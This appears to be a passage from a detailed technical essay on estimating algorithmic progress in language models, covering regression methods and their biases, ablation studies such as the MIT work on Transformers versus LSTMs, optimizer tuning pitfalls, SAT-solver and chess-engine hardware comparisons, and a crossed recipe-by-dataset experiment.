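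Whitfill checked the theorem in simulations that used the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between quality and log dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures illustrate the problem but don't measure its actual size, because they depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

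Training experiments that keep algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the coefficient on the date divided by β, so the higher value suggests that the published rate is about nine times too high. Anson Ho, one of the study's first authors, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a review for Epoch AI.

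Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as only a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many reasons. The formulas above support that caution, because they make it unlikely that selection bias explains the whole gap. If it did, c would be −0.89, and the same selection would also have inflated the coefficient on the date. Correcting both would make the true r negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that, so developers would have had to become steadily worse at using data.

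Some of the gap probably comes from the irreducible loss, E, which the experiments include but Ho and colleagues' preferred equation sets to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. With β at 0.37, ten times more data cuts the other 0.3 to 0.13, so the total falls to 1.83. Assuming that E is zero would give an exponent of 0.04 from the same numbers, even without selection bias. Leaving out E also shrinks the coefficient on the date, so the ratio of the two can stay about right. Ho and colleagues report that leaving out E made no practical difference to their halving time.

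Whitfill's theorem still applies to nearly every regression of this kind, including the later ones. The sign of c is unknown for frontier developers, so the usual estimates could be too high or too low.

### What the remainder contains

Even if a researcher knew the exact effect of compute, the remainder would not isolate the effect of algorithms, because it includes everything else that raised scores. Merali compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured labour and capital do not explain.

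Better data probably accounts for a large part of software progress. Epoch AI points out that if software progress were tenfold a year, it would total about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web text with filtered text and with text that other models had written to teach particular skills. Ho and colleagues' regression can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of algorithms that use the same text better.

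Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also contributes to the remainder, because researchers usually count only the small model's compute. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. Their comparison ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, but the count excludes the compute used to produce the larger model. Distillation may affect estimates less at the frontier. In the Rosetta Stone paper, adding distilled models to the data changed the estimate only from 6-fold to about 5-fold a year, though developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

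Developers can also raise scores by training for the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating models' capabilities separately on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of frontier progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so this is weak evidence of a small effect. The test would also miss any training that improved scores on both groups without making the models more useful.

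Errors in the compute figures also affect the remainder. Random errors make the effect of compute look smaller than it is, which makes software progress look larger. In the earlier example, suppose the true elasticity is 1 and software progress is 3-fold a year. If errors reduce the estimated elasticity to 0.8, software progress appears to be 5.6-fold a year.

A single bad figure can also change a comparison between two models. Mertens and colleagues calculated that between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, scaling added 2.9 to the best model's log-odds, more than the total gain of 2.5. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so they used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. If that is ten times too high, scaling added about 2.1 and no longer accounts for the whole gain. Their broad conclusion, that compute was the main driver at the frontier, held when they repeated the analysis without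 such estimates.

### The range of published estimates

The main estimates differ in their data and methods, and most have very wide intervals.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Rosetta Stone paper, Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Rosetta Stone paper, regression on date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
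| MIRI, overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The range in the first row comes from Epoch AI's review, which used updated data, and is much wider than the one in the original paper. The review mentions that Whitfill found a bug in the original code, though fixing it changed the numbers little.

The published estimates differ enough to support calling either compute or software the main driver. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software progress of 3-fold a year makes up 42% of the growth in effective compute, while 20-fold makes up 67%.

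*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures near 3-fold a year: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3-fold from the falling price of AI. Their agreement is weaker confirmation of that value than it seems, because they measure different things. The first concerns the compute needed to reach a given loss in pre-training, and the last concerns what customers pay to use finished models.

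The highest figures come from studies of catch-up, which means reaching a capability level that another model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit focused on AI risk. It examines models from 2023 to 2025, including their post-training, and fits lines through those that were the most compute-efficient when they appeared. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier, because developers can imitate or distil existing models.

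These regressions often use only a few models, so they can give absurd results. Epoch AI notes that for one capability level, the MIRI analysis implied a 30,000-fold fall per year in the training compute needed. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold.

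In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter argued that the MIRI estimate depended on a few models, including Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. A line that starts from a model with unusually high compute for its capability will fall steeply. Dropping two data points reduced the average from about 58-fold to 44-fold a year and left the median unchanged. At three capability levels that did not involve the disputed models, the fall was still 16- to 26-fold. The commenter accepted that those models were not the main cause.

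The commenter still thought the estimate was too high, because later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or on the test questions. Reasoning models add another problem because they use more compute when answering, which isn't counted in training compute. But the commenter agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up.

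## Removing or reverting one component at a time

A regression combines the effects of every cause except compute into one remainder. To measure what a particular invention contributed, researchers can run an ablation, which means training models with and without it. Because the researchers decide which model gets the invention, a developer's budget or talent can't bias the comparison as it biases a regression. If two training runs differ only in one component, that component caused any difference in loss beyond random variation.

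An ablation measures how much performance a recipe loses without a given component. The component may have added more or less when developers first adopted it, because the rest of the recipe was different then.

### How to run an ablation

1. Choose a loss that every variant can reach, and measure the compute each one needs to reach it. This gives the component's compute-equivalent gain.
2. Retune every variant. The best settings for a new component may be bad for the old one. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers (the rules that update a model's weights during training), lists nine groups of settings to tune for AdamW, the standard optimizer. They include the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. It also recommends giving each optimizer a comparable tuning budget.
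3. Repeat the runs with different random seeds, because small gains correspond to tiny differences in loss.
4. Revert components together as well as singly, since they may depend on each other. Four components give 16 combinations, and Shapley shares require all of them.
5. Repeat the comparison at several scales, to see whether the gain changes with compute.

The third step matters because even a useful saving in compute can change the loss very little. In the study described next, a Transformer's loss was 5.3, of which about 1.9 was irreducible, and the rest fell in proportion to compute^(−0.094). At that point, a 5% saving in compute corresponds to a difference of only 0.016 in loss, and a 17% saving to 0.05. If two runs of the same recipe can differ by 0.02 by chance, one pair of runs can't establish a 5% gain.

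### Single changes and the whole package

The main ablation study of progress in language models is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT. They wanted to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated by regression. They started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. They then reverted one component at a time, tried at least three learning rates for each variant, and compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

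| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation (the nonlinear step in each layer) | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalization before each block (pre-RMSNorm) | Normalization after it (post-RMSNorm) | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine decay of the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |
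| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.87× |

These gains are small, and Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing such a component usually report larger gains from it than later papers that use it as a baseline.

The researchers also built a "Retro" Transformer that used the older activation, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. In the revised version of the paper, going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold one.

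Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting one component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Something similar seems to happen here, since moving the normalization alone caused a 1.87-fold loss, more than reverting normalization and three other components together.

The two mismatches are one finding, because both predictions multiply the same individual gains and are therefore too high by the same factor of about 2.7. The step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer contributes a factor of about 6 either way.

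The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the single gains come from individual runs. According to a footnote in the paper's first version, the combined gain would be 2.7 if calculated from individual training curves, which is still less than the predicted 3.55, but not by much. Multiplying single gains probably overstates the total, though the size of the error is uncertain.

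Training contests avoid part of this problem because they add components in historical order. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss in the least time, and each record builds on earlier ones. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used Anthropic's Claude to sort the gains by type and found that changes to the network's architecture contributed most. Most of the progress in a version of the contest with a medium-sized model came from scaling up inventions from the small one, which suggests that many of those gains carry over to somewhat larger models. But the contest measures time, so its gains include faster code as well as reductions in FLOP.

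### A gap that grows with compute

The measured gains at small scale were far below 22,000, even after Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other papers for components they hadn't tested. To check whether the gains grew with compute, they then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million, using 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes and used the trend to set it for the other sizes.

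For each kind of network, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = b × C^(−β)

If α and β are equal, the lines are parallel on a logarithmic chart and the Transformer's gain is the same at every scale. If α is larger than β, we find by setting the two losses equal that the gain grows in proportion to C^(α/β − 1), where C is the Transformer's compute.

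The LSTM and Transformer lines had clearly different slopes, but the modern and Retro Transformers had nearly the same slope, as did Transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD. The later changes therefore seem to give a fixed saving, at least at these sizes, while the switch from LSTMs gives a saving that grows with scale. The earlier figures of 6.3 and 26 for the Transformer's gain come from the first version of the paper.

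The paper cites earlier studies with mixed results. A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but a 2022 study of translation found little difference in slope between pure Transformers and hybrids with LSTM parts. The 2022 result is weaker evidence against a difference between Transformers and LSTMs than a test of pure LSTMs would be.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model showed that size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute Kaplan's advice would waste, assuming that DeepMind's formula for loss is correct. They didn't run experiments on this change.

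| Training compute | Gain from Chinchilla's advice (calculated from the paper's formula) |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7× |
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 9.4× |

Around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two recommendations nearly coincide, so experiments at that scale would not have revealed the mistake.

### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2023. The revised version gives these gains:

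| Change | Gain | Share of the total in log terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's advice | 352× | 72% | Extrapolated from small runs |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% | Calculated from a published formula |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% | Small runs and other papers |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% | |

The two scale-dependent changes thus make up 88% of the total. The 2.6 is roughly the measured 1.33 multiplied by 2, a factor the researchers took from other papers for mixture-of-experts models. These models use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token.

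An error in the 3.7 factor would change each component's share of the gain but not the total, which depends mainly on the fitted slopes. The researchers took their well-proportioned Retro Transformer and reduced its efficiency by this factor instead of training Transformers by Kaplan's advice. A larger gain for Chinchilla's advice would therefore mean a proportionally smaller one for the switch from LSTMs.

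That dependence is the study's greatest weakness. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM run about 3 × 10¹⁶. The target of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 4.8 orders of magnitude above the largest Transformer run and 5.6 above the largest LSTM run. The fits use only results above 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the Transformer line covers little more than one order of magnitude.

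Over such a distance, small errors in slope produce very large errors in the estimated gain. If α is 0.094 and β is 0.070, the Transformer's gain grows 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Over five more orders of magnitude, changing β to 0.065 would make the estimated gain 3.3 times as large, while changing it to 0.075 would make it 2.8 times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues tested this sensitivity by perturbing the gap between the exponents. Their total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold under one set of perturbations, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold under a wider set.

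The paper's revision shows the same sensitivity. The first version gave a total of 6,930, which still appears in the abstract on the conference's website. The revision halved that total because the gap between the slopes shrank, even though the gain at small scale rose from 6.3 to 7.9. Based on the published totals, the gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from about 2.4-fold to 2.1-fold.

The remaining shortfall against 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers (which split text into units) and many small inventions could explain it. The shortfall may not need explaining, since a factor of 6.5 is well within the uncertainty of their extrapolation, and the 22,000 is itself an extrapolation. For the same reason, an exact match would have confirmed little.

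The assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both papers found that the gain grows with compute. Using 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800, and using 20 would raise it to 33,600, more than the figure the study set out to explain. The estimates differ too much to settle on one, but both support the view that scale-dependent changes dominate.

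### Progress relative to which algorithm?

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical except that each uses more training compute than the last. If compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, as it has at the frontier, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens with compute. Their efficiency gain over ordinary dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of 2.

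In this example, nobody invents anything after the first model. Someone who divides credit between compute and algorithms using LSTMs as the reference would still credit algorithms with 63% growth every year. This growth is the unit of progress that belonged to both compute and recipe in the earlier example, now spread over many years.

The choice also affects predictions of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Using the first version's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency relative to LSTMs rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at frontier compute levels, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Even the smaller gain came almost entirely from the one-time switch to Transformers, so it is weak evidence of how fast algorithms would improve now with compute held constant.

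Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this mostly explains the eight-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues. He says their method would keep finding progress after 2018 even if developers had only scaled up the Transformer. A commenter on his post disagreed, noting that the regression includes many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should find no progress in that period.

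The commenter is right about what the data could show in principle, but the main regression assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate that doesn't depend on compute. When compute rises over time, an improvement that does depend on it can easily end up in the date term. According to Byrnes, Anson Ho broadly accepted this criticism but disputed some details of the ablation study. One of his concerns was that its experiments were too small.

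### A separate set of experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, sorts inventions into compute-independent, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent, which help mainly at large scale. The researchers tested several on small GPT-2-style models. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of up to 3.5. FlashAttention complicates the comparison with the MIT result because it speeds up training without reducing the number of operations.

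The compute-dependent inventions reduced performance in the smallest models and roughly matched the baseline in larger ones. That pattern is consistent with gains at large scale, but the inventions did not improve performance at any size tested. Josephson, a co-author, acknowledges in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the classification relied on the literature as well as on tests of a model with about 165 million parameters.

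The larger figures come from comparisons of published models rather than from ablations. Sanderson and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at a factor of 20 to 50 by comparing the training compute of translation systems in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The upper figure is based on a large Transformer that took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and an ensemble of convolutional networks that took 1.2 × 10²¹, or 52 times as much. An ensemble combines several separately trained models, so its compute overstates what a single competing model would have needed. The two systems also differed in more than one component.

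The two research groups agree that the largest gains depended on scale. Josephson infers that developers with large amounts of compute have an advantage in finding such inventions, because the inventions may look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson, whose work introduced the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed although fewer groups can now afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that leading developers' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. Neither argument includes a measurement of how much experimental compute the discoveries required. The LSTM experiments can't settle the question either, because they only show how much a known invention gains from scale.

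### Badly tuned baselines

An ablation gives a new component too much credit if researchers tune it carefully but leave the old one with poor settings. Optimizers provide the best evidence of how large this error can be. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), for example, reports a nearly twofold speedup from using different learning rates for different parts of the network.

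Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about 500 million parameters, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped. They used the resulting trends to choose settings for the largest model.

Wen and colleagues found that a baseline used in many of these papers was badly tuned. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those reported for many of the new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were about 1.1 times as fast. Wen and colleagues didn't test the sharpness paper's method, but they list the paper among those that used the poorly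 tuned baseline.

Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make the test fair. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Stopping training early can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers sometimes reverses as the learning rate falls near the end.

Even careful studies can disagree. Another 2025 comparison ranked an optimizer called Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. They attribute most of the difference to batch size. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, which suited their hardware, while the most thorough tuning in the other study used batches of at most 100,000. A gain can therefore depend on the machines available as well as the amount of compute.

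A gain that shrinks with scale in one study may grow in another. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) confirmed that ordinary Muon saved only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version that keeps the size of the weights fixed saved 20–30%, and its advantage grew with longer training.

A twofold error from tuning is larger than any single gain in the MIT study's table. SGD performed very badly with batches above 128, so testing it there would have made AdamW's gain look much larger than the reported 1.87. Gundlach and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and SGD settings recommended by a recent paper.

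The LSTM is harder to tune fairly because researchers have spent years improving Transformers at scale but little effort on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues gave all their models equal tuning resources, but equal effort doesn't guarantee equally good settings. When they turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. If the LSTM's exponent is about 0.07, that one change reduced loss as much as a sevenfold increase in compute would, which is nearly the whole 7.9-fold gap. They corrected this problem, but other poor settings could remain, and any that hurt larger LSTMs more than smaller ones would exaggerate the difference between the slopes.

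### Components that make scale possible

Some inventions save little or no compute at small scale but make larger runs practical. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a Transformer needs to keep track of earlier text. Josephson puts its compute-equivalent gain in training at about 1, meaning almost no savings, yet it became important as models and contexts grew. An ablation on a small model with short text would show almost no benefit. If a large run fails without the component, the component has no finite compute-equivalent gain at that scale.

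Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so they couldn't measure the value of components that help with long documents. They also note that RMSNorm and newer learning-rate schedules make training more stable, and that methods for splitting a model across many chips make large runs possible. Their measurements capture little or none of the benefit of such components, even though the growth in compute depended on some of them.

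Byrnes points out that analysts can also count engineering improvements twice. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. Compared with the original setup, though, the developer has only gained more chips. An analyst who credits algorithms with a factor of 1.5 and also counts the full increase in chips has counted the same gain twice.

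Published figures support his view that such work mostly offsets the difficulties of scale. A commenter on his post listed utilization of 30% for a 2019 system on one chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Without better engineering, utilization would probably have fallen as clusters grew. The engineers' contribution is the difference between actual utilization and that lower level, which the stable figures don't measure.

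### Data, post-training and untested components

Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning method have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He starts from the MIT results and adds allowances for untested components. A commenter objected that the study had tested six inventions, while recent models from DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI use dozens more. One of these is Muon, which the commenter estimated roughly doubles efficiency. The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that this estimate is too high. One of the MIT researchers replied that their study covers only 2012 to early 2023, so most of the inventions the commenter listed fall outside it.

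The MIT study also ran no dataset ablations, which is a larger omission. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so comparing losses can't easily show which training text makes a model more capable. Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, to illustrate how much data could matter. Nanochat cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might be the product of factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Only the product can be calculated from the two prices, and many other sets of factors would fit equally well.

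The ablations also leave out post-training, because its benefits show up in task performance, not in pre-training loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes. But it describes the evidence as inconclusive. A proper ablation would need to repeat the reinforcement learning on base models of several sizes and measure their performance on tasks outside the training set. Forethought knows of no accepted way to measure that kind of generalization.

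## Combining old and new recipes, data and machines

Developers changed their training data and recipes during the same years, and the value of a new recipe may depend on the data it is used with. Ablations that hold the data fixed can't show this dependence. Researchers can measure it with a crossed design, in which they run every version of one factor with every version of another.

With an old and a new version of each factor, there are four combinations. Write y(recipe, data) for the score of each one:

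recipe's effect with old data = y(new, old) − y(old, old)

recipe's effect with new data = y(new, new) − y(old, new)

The average of these is the recipe's main effect, and the second minus the first is the interaction. If the interaction is zero, the gains from recipe and data add up to the total gain, and the order in which they are credited doesn't change the size of either.

The drawback of testing every combination is that two factors with seven versions each require 49 runs, while changing one factor at a time from a single starting pair requires only 13. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that controlled studies of language models usually change a single part of the recipe, and that even this is expensive. It analyses 92 existing models instead, which brings back the selection problem that regressions have.

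### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

Crossing is much cheaper for programs that don't have to learn. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and determines whether any assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a 1999 computer and a 2019 one. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. These are the average numbers solved, from the extended version of the study:

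| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 2003 | 41 | 91 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 92 | 186 |

The new machine alone added 50 solved formulas and the new solvers alone added 51, but together they added 145. The extra 44 are the interaction. Each change alone multiplied the number solved by about 2.2, so independent effects would multiply to a 4.9-fold joint gain, slightly more than the actual 4.5-fold gain. The two changes therefore reinforce each other when we count formulas, but not when we use ratios. The newest solvers on the newest machine also solved close to the maximum of 200 formulas, which may have hidden some of the joint gain.

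Some of the interaction arises because algorithms differ in how much they gain from a faster machine. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different generations. His version of the standard method of the early 1990s solved 6 formulas on either machine. His version of its successor, which learns from each dead end to avoid similar ones, solved 30 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. The winner of a 2019 solver competition solved only 72 on the old machine, 28 fewer than another solver of its generation. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

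The results also depend on which programs represent an era. In the first version of the study, Fichte and colleagues used two different old solvers, and the old solvers solved an average of only 27 more formulas on the new machine, instead of 50. They later dropped one of those solvers because it had a bug in how it read its input and the other because it gave wrong answers.

Chess engines allow a similar comparison. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about 8 times as fast at running the engine. Software therefore supplied about 5 doublings and hardware about 3, so hardware accounted for 38% of the combined gain on a log scale. An attempt to go back further failed because Rebel 6, a much older engine, lost all 1,000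 games, which showed that its opponent was better but not by how much.

These experiments are easier than their equivalents in AI because the old programs still run and the task hasn't changed. A chess engine from 2013 plays the same game on a new machine, and a formula from an old competition still has the same answer. Even so, Fichte and colleagues struggled to find working copies of old solvers and compared the search to "digging through a burnt library".

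A language model can't be moved to new data in this way because its training data has already shaped its weights, so researchers have to train a new model for every combination of recipe and data. The tests also have to be easy enough for the weakest combination to score above chance, or they will have the same problem as the match against Rebel.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast often covers AI, and his co-author Han published such an experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public training recipe and one public collection of text. Each recipe included the network's architecture, optimizer, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. The first recipe was GPT-2's, and the last was that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

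The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, is far larger. Its creators selected pages with a classifier, a small model that predicts which text will be useful for training.

Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the same dataset to find the best balance of size and data. Every model had the same tokenizer and context length. To set learning rates, they tested several rates at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to the best rates. For OLMo 2 they used the rates its developers recommend for small models.

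Loss isn't a fair way to compare datasets, so the compute-equivalent gains were based on scores from OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Each score used came from at least three runs with different random seeds.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for recipes. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a log scale, the data gain was 1.9 times the recipe gain.

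Newer datasets and recipes did not always score higher. Models trained on the Pile scored well below those trained on OpenWebText, an older dataset. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, and Patel and Han think that little of this helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. GPT-NeoX's recipe scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, but achieved a lower loss on held-out text. Different tests could therefore have shown quite different gains, and Patel and Han expect that coding tests would have.

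### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent. Their evidence is a grid of all 49 combinations, each trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They fitted the scores with

score = average + recipe effect + data effect

and this explained 88% of the variance. Interactions and noise account for the other 12%.

The paper's own figure for the joint gain does not fit well with this conclusion. If the gains were independent, switching from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions should have produced a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

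If Patel and Han measured both single gains from the 2019 pair, the missing factor of three affects the split a good deal:

| Order of the changes | Gain from recipe | Gain from data | Data's share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe first, then data | 3.7× | 4.1× | 52% |
| Data first, then recipe | 1.25× | 12.0× | 92% |
| Average of both orders | 2.1× | 7.0× | 72% |

On these figures, the new recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain with the old data but only a 1.25-fold gain with the new data. Data accounts for at least half of the total gain whichever we change first, which supports the finding that data mattered at least as much as recipes. But the figures contradict the claim that their effects are independent, at least when we measure gains in compute.

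An additive model can fit well even when there is a large interaction, because R² measures how much of the variation between scores the model captures, and most of that variation comes from the two factors' separate effects when both are large. The logarithms of the gains for the four corner combinations are 0, 0.57, 1.08 and 1.18. An additive model explains 94% of their variance, although the interaction removes two-thirds of the expected joint gain. In the SAT experiment, an additive model explains 95% of the variance in the four averages but misses the extra 44 formulas.

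The regression also used test scores, while the gains are in units of compute. Suppose the first tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points to a score, and the next adds 4. A new recipe and a new dataset each add 2 points, so each alone is worth 10 times the compute. Together they add 4 points, so an additive model fits the scores perfectly. But gaining 4 points takes only 32 times the compute, less than the 100 times we would get by multiplying the two separate gains. Small models could plausibly behave like this on multiple-choice tests, since their scores stay close to guessing until they reach a certain level of ability. In that case, recipes and data could affect scores independently, and the joint gain in compute would still fall well short of 44.

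Several features of the experiment could also have contributed to the gap:

- Chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The yearly gains have ranges of 1.19–1.29 for recipes, 1.45–1.57 for data and 1.49–1.65 for both together. If these are one standard deviation on each side and the errors are independent, the shortfall is about 2.3 standard errors. Patel and Han say the recipe gains are less certain than their ranges suggest, because they did limited tuning.
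- A compute-equivalent gain can depend on the score at which researchers measure it. If the three gains refer to different scores, they need not multiply even without an interaction.
- Patel and Han had to extrapolate the gains for GPT-NeoX and the Pile beyond their data. This is unlikely to explain the gap, which involves only the 2019 and 2025 versions.
- Each cell of the grid had only one seed, so the 12% of variance left over can't be divided between noise and interaction. Removing noise would raise the 88%. On the other hand, the additive model fits 13 numbers to 49 scores, and the usual correction for that lowers it to 84%.

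The best check would be to train the four corner combinations at several budgets, with several seeds each, and compare how much compute each combination needs to reach the same score.

### What the experiment leaves out

Patel and Han give reasons to expect data to matter less at the frontier than in their experiments, where even the largest models were tiny by current standards. A small model has little capacity, so low-quality text harms it more than it would a large model. At the frontier, strict filtering may also leave too little text for a long training run, so the developer has to repeat the same pages many times. Patel and Han also think recipe improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that the reported gains don't measure.

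The experiment also left out text written by other models, text written by paid experts and newly collected sources, which could make data look less important than it was. Most of the datasets were different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the experiment measures progress in choosing text from a mostly fixed supply.

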